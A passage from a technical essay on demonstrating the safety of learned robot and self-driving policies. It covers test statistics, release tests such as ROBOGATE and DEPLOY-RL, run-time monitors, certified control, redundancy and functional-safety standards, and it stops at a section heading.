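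A high success rate therefore puts no limit on how often a robot fails dangerously, unless the scorers count every dangerous event as a failed trial. Even then, a true success rate of 99% would mean only that dangerous failures occur in at most 1% of tasks, and in the example, 180 people a year were injured at that rate. The success rate also puts no limit on how severe the failures are, because a dropped T-shirt and a dropped pan of boiling water each count as one failure.

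A robot's success rate can also improve while the danger stays the same. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) separates erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans contradict each other and the robot may hit something, from failures in which the robot stalls or drifts without making progress. Only erratic failures call for immediate intervention. Suppose a robot stalls in 40 tasks out of 1,000 and has a collision in one. If its developer eliminates every stall, its success rate rises from 95.9% to 99.9%, but it still has one collision in 1,000 tasks.

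Some abilities that raise success rates may also add hazards. GEN-1 sometimes improvises, for instance by shaking a bag to settle its contents or reaching for a falling object. Generalist acknowledges that this can be a liability as well as a strength. Reaching for a falling sock is helpful, but grabbing quickly at a falling knife could injure someone standing beside the robot.

According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), benchmarks for general-purpose policies concentrate on how well a policy copes with unfamiliar conditions, rather than on repeatability, speed or safety. Measuring how often a robot fails to avoid people also requires trials in which it encounters them, so a thousand perfect trials in an empty room don't test that behaviour.

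### A different kitchen

A test's results apply only to conditions like those tested, even if the test counts every dangerous event. Engineers call a difference between the tested conditions and those in use a distribution shift. Suppose a developer tests a robot at clearing cups from kitchen tables. A family buys one, puts a patterned cloth on the table and accidentally knocks the robot's camera slightly sideways. The camera change is less obvious than the cloth but may matter more, because policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background texture.

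Suppose the collision rate in this example is one in 10,000 tasks with a straight camera and one in 100 with a crooked one. If 2% of homes have a crooked camera, those homes add two collisions per 10,000 tasks across the fleet, making the overall rate about three times what the developer measured. More trials with a straight camera would make the developer's figure more precise, but it would still be only about a third of the fleet's actual rate.

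A change in the wording of a request can also be a distribution shift. BusinessGhana reports that a robot running π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 5% of early attempts to use an air fryer. After a researcher spent about half an hour rewording the instructions, it succeeded in 95% of attempts at the same task with the same appliance. Most owners will not spend half an hour rewording instructions.

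Developers do test in unfamiliar places. *π0.7* (2026) includes trials in four kitchens and two bedrooms not in the training data, and Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) scores a simulated humanoid in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. But the number of rooms matters as well as the number of trials. If a robot behaved perfectly in six randomly chosen rooms, the tester could be 95% confident only that it would have trouble in less than about 39% of rooms. *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) concludes that systematic testing under realistic changes in conditions remains limited.

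### ROBOGATE

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, proposes a release test for factory robots that counts collisions separately from success. A policy has to meet all five thresholds in simulation:

- At least 92% of its grasps succeed.
- Its average time per task is at most 1.1 times that of a baseline controller.
- It has no collisions.
- It drops the object in at most 3% of runs.
- It misses the object at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

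The zero-collision threshold is less strict than it looks. With only 68 scenarios in the test suite, a policy that collides an average of once per 100 tasks has a 50% chance of meeting it. The scenarios include transparent objects, poor light and clutter, but no people.

Kim also searches for the boundary where failures begin. In the first stage, a scripted controller (one that follows written rules) attempts 20,000 simulated pick-and-place tasks, half on each of two robot arms. These runs spread evenly over properties such as the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. The second stage adds 10,000 runs on one of the arms, a Franka Panda, in the region where it had succeeded 30 to 70% of the time. From the Franka runs Kim derives the friction coefficient at which the robot succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ in kilograms:

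$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the formula.) The second stage also helped a statistical model tell risky conditions from safe ones. Given one failed run and one successful run, the model rated the failed run as riskier 78% of the time, up from 75%.

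This search finds the conditions in which a robot becomes unreliable at its task, which is useful to a factory manager. A safety limit would have to be far inside that boundary, because at the boundary the robot fails half the time. Kim nevertheless suggests keeping the friction coefficient above 0.49, the value at which average success crosses 50%, as an operating limit. Because the search concentrates runs where failures are common, it also reveals little about conditions in which the robot fails once in 10,000 tasks.

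Kim then tested seven learned policies, two of them versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6. All seven had a success rate of 0% across the 68 scenarios, but their collision rates ranged from 0% to 97%. Three of them, including a version of GR00T with extra training, missed the object every time and never collided with anything. SmolVLA, a smaller model, collided in 66 scenarios.

The scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, but on the same arm, scripted control had succeeded in only 33% of the 10,000 evenly spread runs. The choice of scenarios strongly affects the success rate.

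Kim's main finding is that the GR00T version with extra training succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO, a standard benchmark in a different simulator. Kim attributes the drop to 0% to differences in images, physics and objects between the simulators, and rules out a fault in the test software because the scripted controller passed. That pass does not quite rule out a fault, because a scripted controller probably depends on neither the camera images nor the step that converts a model's outputs into joint movements. A fault in either could have made every learned policy fail without affecting the script. Seven scores of exactly zero, even in the easiest scenarios, make such a fault more plausible. Kim also works for the company behind ROBOGATE. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since introduced GR00T 2. A steep drop is still credible in itself. Kim cites earlier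 work in which models that scored over 90% on LIBERO fell to almost zero within the same simulator when researchers moved objects or reworded instructions.

### DEPLOY-RL

A release test whose only outcomes are approve and reject will sometimes approve a policy on weak evidence. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, add a third outcome, abstain. Their method assesses policies that learned by trial and error to control industrial processes, and they tried it on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant.

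The operator first writes a "deployment contract". It lists the conditions the policy has to handle, the highest acceptable failure probability (5%), the acceptable chance of a wrong approval (10%) and a conventional controller to fall back on. The method then simulates the policy mainly in conditions that are close to its failure boundary and likely under the contract. A trained classifier turns the results into a risk estimate $\hat p$. Because this estimate may be too low, the method adds a margin $q$, large enough to cover the classifier's underestimates for about 90% of 500 other policies whose safety the researchers had already checked. The decision follows from the two numbers:

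| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| $\hat p + q \le 0.05$ | Deploy |
| $\hat p > 0.05$ | Reject |
| Anything else | Abstain and use the conventional controller |

In the simulations, 4.4% of the approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of the 14 alternatives. The method produced a definite decision for 88.6% of policies.

The 4.4% is a measured result. The mathematical guarantee is weaker, allowing up to a 10% chance that a submitted policy is both unsafe and approved. If the method approves half of all submissions, as many as a fifth of the approved policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the contract describing real conditions. When the researchers made conditions differ from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it rose to 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but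 someone has to notice that conditions have changed.

### How far these figures are from safety-function rates

DEPLOY-RL can correctly approve a policy that fails in one run out of 20. A run in the paper mill lasts eight hours, so this is one failure in 160 hours. If the household robots do their 50 tasks in ten hours, their collision rates also convert to hourly figures:

| Evidence or requirement | Failures per hour it allows |
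|---|---|
| 68 ROBOGATE scenarios without a collision | 0.2 |
| 300 trials without a collision | 0.05 |
| DEPLOY-RL approval in the paper mill | 0.006 |
| SIL 1 | 0.00001 |
| Performance level d, the 2011 default for industrial robots | 0.000001 |

The rows count different kinds of failure. In the paper mill, a policy fails when it scores too low on a combined measure of worst cases, recovery time and broken limits on the paper's weight and moisture. The last two rows count dangerous hardware failures of a protective function, such as an emergency stop. Jang and colleagues do not offer their method as a substitute for certification in fields such as aviation and medical devices. Still, the best of the three tests differs from the most lenient safety requirement by a factor of about 600, which is too large for differences in definition to explain.

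More trials of the same kind will not close the gap. To show fewer than one collision in a million hours, the household robot would need 15 million collision-free trials, which would take XDOF's six stations 86 years to run. A designer who needs that rate has to get it from a part of the machine other than the learned policy.

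## Designing the machine so that safety does not rest on the unverified part

Engineers usually let the learned policy choose the machine's movements and add a separate, much simpler run-time monitor that can block them. Suppose a household robot's policy sends it dangerously towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 10,000. The robot then endangers someone once in ten million hours, which is the limit for SIL 3. Showing this by testing the whole robot would take 30 million failure-free hours, whereas testing the two parts separately takes 3,000 failure-free hours for the policy and 30,000 demands on the monitor, which engineers can stage in a laboratory. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the policy does, which is hard to establish.

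Software engineers call the parts that safety depends on the trusted base. Anything outside it can fail without hurting anyone, so only the trusted base needs proof. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the trusted base has to be small because proof takes so much work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. A large neural network that interprets camera images is much harder to verify.

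### How a monitor decides when to stop

A monitor for a robot arm repeats a short routine many times a second. It measures the distance to the nearest person, calculates how much distance the arm needs to stop in time, and commands a stop if the gap is too small. This is speed and separation monitoring. Its rules come from the specification ISO/TS 15066, whose content is now in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, according to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions. A simplified version of the formula appears in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*:

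$$S = (v_r+v_h)\,t_{react} + \left(\frac{v_r}{2}+v_h\right)t_{stop} + C + Z$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_h$ are the speeds at which the robot and the person approach each other. Both keep moving during the reaction time. While the robot brakes, its average speed is half its starting speed, but the person may not slow down. $C$ is the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give 1.6 m/s as the constant value for the person's speed.

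For an arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, with invented margins, the distance is:

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking closer | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| Arm moving before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Arm braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins for reach and measurement | assumed | 0.31 m |
| Total | | 1.20 m |

At half the speed, with the same braking force, the arm needs only 0.80 m. The monitor can therefore slow the arm as someone approaches and stop it only if they come closer still.

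Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time, including time spent on perception, adds 26 cm. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate people and measured the delay between a flash of light and the robot slowing down. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. They took the longest delay in 300 seconds of measurement as each network's maximum, but a test that short would almost certainly miss a delay that happens once a day. They describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

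Ordinary safety sensors avoid much of this difficulty because they don't identify what is approaching. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the robot therefore slows down for an automated cart just as it would for a person. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart and allowing carts to come closer. This would save time, but a person misclassified as a cart would lose part of the safety distance, and clothing weakens the heat signal the cameras rely on.

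Designers can also limit how hard the robot hits someone. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but it moves slowly enough to keep force and pressure below thresholds set for each part of the body. A robot that always keeps to such a speed does not need to detect the person. Bricher and Müller's robot slows to this speed only when someone comes near, which shortened its working cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. However, the safe speed depends on what the robot is holding. A speed that is harmless with an empty padded gripper may be dangerous with a kitchen knife, and a robot running a household policy might pick one up.

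For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the equivalent limit is the stopping distance:

$$d = v\,t_{react} + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

With a reaction time of half a second and braking $b$ of 6 m/s², a car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h. If a wet road halves the braking, the distance at 50 km/h rises to 39 metres. The monitor therefore needs data on the state of the road, or it has to use the worst-case value of $b$. If it checks ten times a second, it also has to add the distance the car covers between checks, which is 1.4 metres at 50 km/h.

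Engineers have used the same idea for decades under the name Simplex. A complex controller runs the machine while a simple, carefully verified one runs alongside it. The designer works out the recovery region, which is the set of all states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. When the machine reaches the boundary of that region, the simple controller takes over. In the braking example, a car at 50 km/h leaves the region when the obstacle is 23 metres away, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Jackson and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 777, in which a second flight controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, backs up the complex one.

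### Why a simple monitor may not see enough

Simplex guards against errors in the controller but assumes that the controller's input is correct. In a driverless car, perception is usually less trustworthy than control. If a monitor gets its list of obstacles from the car's main perception system and that system misses a cyclist, the monitor will approve a turn across the cyclist's path.

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception and concluded that this would not work. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot be all three. If it brakes only when at least a tenth of its laser measurements hit something too close, it can miss a motorcycle that blocks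 less than a tenth of the view. If the threshold is lower, falling snow can trigger it. Software that distinguishes snow from motorcycles would solve the problem but be hard to verify.

Monitors that lack one of these properties can still prevent many injuries. Automatic emergency braking, for example, often brakes too late to avoid a collision, so it cannot support a claim that the car will not hit anything, but it can make the collision less severe.

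### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' alternative relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller must send the monitor a certificate with every action it proposes. The certificate contains the action, selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe, and sometimes an interpretation of those readings, such as where the lane lines are. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select which readings to include but cannot fabricate any.

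Their worked example is a car that wants to continue straight ahead in falling snow. Its laser scanner, or lidar, measures the distance to whatever reflects each beam. A reflection from 40 metres away is direct evidence that nothing blocked that beam for 40 metres. The controller removes the reflections it attributes to snowflakes and puts the rest into the certificate. The monitor then checks three properties:

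- Distance: no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points extend to the edges of the lane and from the bottom of the checked area to the top.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set maximum.

If all three hold, no object both wider and taller than the largest gaps can be within the stopping distance. The monitor doesn't need to identify snow. If the controller misclassifies a branch as snow and leaves out its reflections, the missing points create a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

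This monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the team proved the monitor's code correct by hand. They also tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The car continued through the confetti. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor blocked the car's movement.

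The proof has limits. A tall, thin post can fit between the scanner's points and go undetected. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the car stops for both. The scanner and the brakes remain in the trusted base and can fail. The certificate describes the lane at one moment, and a cyclist may ride into it a moment later. The cars in the invented fleet misjudge cyclists towing trailers. A trailer directly ahead would leave a hole whether or not the perception system recognised it, but the fleet's failures happen when a car turns across a cyclist riding beside it. The straight-ahead example doesn't cover the space the car is about to enter or the speed of anyone approaching that space, and a certificate for the turn would have to cover both.

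### A safety module for robot foundation models

Certified control also requires a controller that can justify its actions, which a single network trained to turn images directly into movements may not be able to do. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits such a controller into two parts. A large foundation model interprets the camera images and the instruction, then passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the final action. It is small enough for existing tools to analyse.

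The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. For example, the robot must not drive forward when the lidar shows an obstacle close ahead. The analysis looks for input regions where the small network follows the rules whatever numbers the large model sends, so a hallucination in the large model cannot cause a violation there. Outside those certified regions, a shield checks each action and replaces any unsafe one. Inside them, the robot acts without this check.

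The results in simulation were:

| Task | Inputs certified | Success without and with shield | Violations without and with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% |

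The ready-made model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about 1% of its actions. A real indoor robot collided in 5 of 18 runs without the shield and in none of 18 with it, and succeeded in 11 of 18 either way. The difference is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

The guarantee is that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. That is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's operating time. If the indoor robot with the custom model visited all inputs equally often, the bound would allow an unsafe action in 0.4% of its steps. At four steps a second, this is up to 57 unsafe actions an hour. The true figure may be far lower, and an unsafe action need not end in a collision, but the bound alone is far too weak to show a rate of one failure in a million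 hours. If the robot spent much of its time in an unsafe part of the certified region, the rate could exceed 57 an hour.

The sensors can also miss obstacles. The indoor robot has 11 laser beams across 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 31 cm apart at a distance of one metre, and a child's leg fits between them. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

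### Driving rules that engineers can prove

On a road, the limit also has to allow for what other drivers may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote a set of rules for this at the company Mobileye and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns common-sense principles, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. The minimum gap behind another car is

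$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{max}$. The rear car may accelerate by up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes by at least $b_{min}$.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake by at least $b_{min}$ after its response time until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car works by induction. The car starts from a safe gap, so the gap must become unsafe before any collision. When it first does, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper response. Once the response has ended, the same argument applies again. The proof also holds in heavy traffic, because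 the car can apply the rule to each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result.

The proof depends on its parameters, which are assumptions about other people. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 79 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum rises to 90 metres, and a gap of 79 metres is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Assuming that the front car might stop instantly would raise it to 135 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters.

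The rules guarantee only that the car will not cause a collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent every one. If a pedestrian waiting at a red light steps out when the car is too close to stop, the rules do not hold the car responsible, but the pedestrian's injury still counts towards any limit on total injuries.

The rules also do not help if the car measures the gap wrongly or does not see the other vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, as something to measure, and aim for no more than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Checking this directly would take over a billion hours of recorded driving. They propose instead to build three perception systems on different technologies and follow the majority. If each system misses a danger with probability at most $p$ and reports a false one with probability at most $p$, the chance that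 the majority makes either mistake is at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ is 1 if the systems fail independently. In that case, each system could fail about once in 77,000 hours and the car would still meet the target, so about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough.

The saving disappears if the systems make the same mistakes. If each pair shared 5% of its failures, the bound on the combined error rate would be nearly 4,000 times the target.

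### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a robot has two separate channels for detecting a person, each channel misses one person in 10,000, and either can stop the robot. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person one time in 100 million. If 5% of each channel's misses are shared, both miss the same person about one time in 200,000, which is 500 times as often.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general relation. If $\rho$ now stands for the correlation between the two channels' failures, then for small $p$

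$$p_{system} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

| Correlation between failures | Both channels fail once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million demands |
| 0.001 | 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.05 | 200,000 |
| 0.6 | 17,000 |

Even at a correlation of 0.05, adding the second channel makes the robot twenty times as safe. But cutting each channel's failure rate tenfold then cuts the pair's failure rate only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold it would be if the channels were independent.

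It is reasonable to assume that parts in two computers with separate housings and power supplies will wear out independently. Butler and Finelli explain that the same assumption is not justified for software, because software faults come from human reasoning and different people can make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Two versions with that failure rate would fail together on about one input in two million if their failures were independent. The versions failed together much more often than that assumption predicted, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Other researchers confirmed the result.

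Testing can reveal shared failures when they are common, but it cannot rule out very rare ones. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

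Learned perception appears to have the same problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when they were trained on the same data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they were trained on separate data. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. In the letter test with separate data and different architectures, each network was wrong about 10% of the time. Both were wrong on roughly 6.5% of letters, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate.

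These were simple networks with high error rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that the results do not transfer directly to cameras, lidar and radar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a reasonable case that such sensors fail differently, since bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar more than cameras. But sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail for the same reason. If nobody thought of bicycle trailers when collecting training data, all three systems may misjudge them. Proving that the correlation between their failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system, so the argument for independence has to come largely from the design.

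The same caution applies to a policy and its monitor. In the household robot, if glare causes 5% of the policy's dangerous movements and blinds the monitor at the same time, the robot endangers someone once in 20,000 hours, not once in ten million.

### False alarms and the missing safe state

Letting either channel stop the machine reduces missed dangers but roughly doubles false alarms. For a slow robot arm, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. For a car at speed with another close behind, it can cause a collision. If a monitor checks ten times a second and brakes hard without reason once in a million checks, it does so about once in 28 hours of driving. The fleet of 2,000 cars, which drives 20,000 hours a day, would brake needlessly about 720 times a day. If one in 1,000 of these stops caused a rear-end collision, the monitor would cause about 260 collisions a year. Its designer therefore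 needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed dangers. Certified control adds another source of false alarms, because a controller fault can produce a bad certificate when the road is clear.

Stopping is also not always safe, even when the alarm is justified. A robot arm can usually stop and lock its joints, but if it has trapped someone against a table, it has to release them. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger. To reach the hard shoulder, it may have to change lanes and drive for perhaps another half a minute, possibly using the perception system that caused the alarm. It needs enough working sensors, computing, steering and power to finish the manoeuvre without the failed part.

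The backup system has to work only briefly. If it fails once in 1,000 hours of use, its chance of failing during a 30-second manoeuvre is one in 120,000. This assumes that it is working when the car needs it, so the car has to test it regularly. A passenger who has been watching a film is not a dependable substitute. A remote human can also make mistakes, as one did when a robotaxi met a stopped school bus.

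A walking humanoid stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so if a monitor cuts the power, the robot falls, perhaps onto the person the monitor was meant to protect. Blocking a step that the robot needs for balance can also make it fall. The monitor therefore has to intervene early enough for the robot to crouch or kneel, and the trusted base has to include the sensors, motors and balancing software that perform this movement. Designers can reduce the risk of injury from a fall by making the robot lighter or by keeping people farther away than its height, but a robot that helps someone out of bed can't keep that distance.

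## What safety standards require when the rate cannot be measured

A run-time monitor also contains software, and its developer can seldom test it long enough to demonstrate the claimed failure rate. A SIL 3 function that runs continuously would need 30 million hours of testing without a failure. Functional safety standards therefore allow a substitute for measuring the rate. The developer follows a prescribed process, keeps the design within certain limits and has independent people check the work, and these requirements are stricter where a failure would do more harm. The assessor then accepts the software for its grade without knowing how often it fails.

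IEC 61508 sets out this exchange in tables. The 2010 edition lists techniques for each stage of software development and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each SIL. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to justify the omission to the assessor. Two things that become stricter are how much of the code the tests have to exercise and who carries out the final assessment:

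| Level | Highly recommended test coverage | Independent assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Every function called | A person |
| SIL 2 | Every statement run | A person or a department |
| SIL 3 | Every branch taken | A department or an organisation |
| SIL 4 | Every condition shown to change the outcome by itself | An organisation |

Where the table gives a choice of assessor, the more independent one is needed if the design is new or complicated, or if the team has no experience with similar designs.

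Suppose a monitor's code stops a robot arm if a person is too close or if a sensor reports a fault. One test with a person nearby runs the stop command, so it covers every statement. A second test, with nobody nearby and no sensor fault, covers the other branch, in which the arm keeps moving. Only SIL 4 calls for a third test, in which a sensor fault alone has to stop the arm. Without that test, a programmer's failure to connect the fault signal might go unnoticed.

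Voting on a new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition has more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of those who check the work. It also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function needs and the "systematic capability" its development achieved, which is a grade for how well the process guards against design mistakes.

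### Where the learned component sits

The 2010 edition gives little guidance to developers of learned components. Its table of software design techniques marks fault correction by AI as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Other standards have the same gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of the technical report TR 5469, notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

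TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers three arrangements. AI can perform part of a safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to develop a safety function. The report divides these further into usage levels, shown here with examples from a household robot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | A network recognises a person and stops the arm |
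| A2 | Supports the safety function without deciding | A network reports that a sensor is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | An AI tool writes part of the monitor's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A learned policy moves the arm and a conventional monitor guards it |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | A speech network plays music on an isolated computer |

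A learned policy affects safety even when a monitor guards against its dangerous movements, because the policy determines how often the monitor has to act. ISO/IEC's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes this demand rate, an effect designers can easily underrate. The household robot endangered someone only once in ten million hours because its policy moved dangerously only once in 1,000 hours. If an update made that once in ten hours, the robot would endanger someone once in 100,000 hours with the same monitor, which would take it from the limit for SIL 3 to the limit for SIL 1.

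The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give the component the properties it needs. Nobody can yet identify such methods for class III. The small network that Corsi and colleagues analysed mathematically would plausibly belong in class II, and the large model that feeds it in class III, but this classification is a judgement.

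Under the draft scope given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new IEC 61508 applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It doesn't cover class III software, although a developer may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469, a technical report that contains no requirements. The first part of the new series will contain requirements for the same three arrangements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and the other parts contain guidance and examples. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

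### Three standards for one car

The standard that applies to a car depends on why the car failed. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist who is towing a trailer. If a memory fault had changed a number in the car's perception network, the car malfunctioned, and ISO 26262 covers the hazard. ISO 21448 applies if the computer worked perfectly but the network had never learned to recognise trailers, because the design was inadequate even though nothing malfunctioned.

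The software part of ISO 26262 assumes that people write the code. In 2024, UL expected the third edition to adapt this part to machine learning and to be published no earlier than 2027 (*What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*). The edition's part on supporting processes reached the draft international standard stage in October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It covers the whole life of a learned component, including its safety requirements, training data, testing, error analysis, software tools and monitoring in use. According to the document, the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that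 its AI is safe. The other standards cover the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

A developer following IEC 61508 can compare its work with a list of techniques that a committee chose. ISO/PAS 8800 instead requires the developer to choose many of the measures and thresholds itself and then persuade an assessor that they are sufficient.

### Stopping for a person

Betschinske and colleagues summarise the nine working clauses of ISO 21448, which run from specification to field monitoring. For example, the developer of the hypothetical fleet could apply them to stopping for a person who steps into the road.

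The developer first specifies what the car should do, for example detect anyone entering its path and stop in time from up to 50 km/h. In that example, the hazardous behaviour is braking too late or not at all. ISO 21448 lets the developer set a hazardous behaviour aside only if each resulting hazard is generally controllable or generally harmless, and a collision with a pedestrian is neither. The developer also has to consider hazards outside the operating domain, such as a car approved for dry weather getting caught in snow.

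The developer next sets the acceptance criterion. If each of the 2,000 cars meets five such people a day, the fleet has 3.65 million encounters a year. Suppose one failure in 20 seriously injures someone and the developer can justify one such injury a year. The fleet may then fail at most 20 times a year, or once in 182,500 encounters.

The developer then searches for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that would expose them, which ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions. For example, the perception network may have been trained on little data showing people carrying large objects. A man crossing with a sheet of plywood could then be a triggering condition, because the car recognises him only at 15 metres and needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

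The developer can add a sensor, improve the network or restrict how the car operates. At 30 km/h the stopping distance is ten metres, so a lower speed limit on streets with parked cars would solve this problem. After any such change, the developer must review the specification again, because the change may create new hazards. For example, drivers behind a slow car may be tempted to overtake it near a crossing.

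Once the design seems adequate, the developer chooses tests, sets their pass marks and justifies both. For known scenarios, engineers can run the network on recorded images and drive the car at a dummy holding plywood. They must also show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. ISO 21448 recommends long-term fleet tests and exploring real traffic for this purpose.

By the $3/p$ rule, showing that the criterion is met takes about 550,000 encounters without a failure, which 20 test cars would need 15 years to collect. ISO 21448 keeps the criterion but allows the developer to combine methods and argue that together they are sufficient. Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no wide agreement on how much testing is required in general.

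Reviewers then examine all the results and the argument, and recommend for or against release. If the car goes into service, the developer has to keep checking whether the risk estimate was right. The estimate of 20 failures a year implies five in the first three months. If there are 15, the true rate is probably well above the estimate, and the argument for release no longer holds. But the count may miss some failures, because the car will not report a person it never detected, such as the man with the plywood.

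### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

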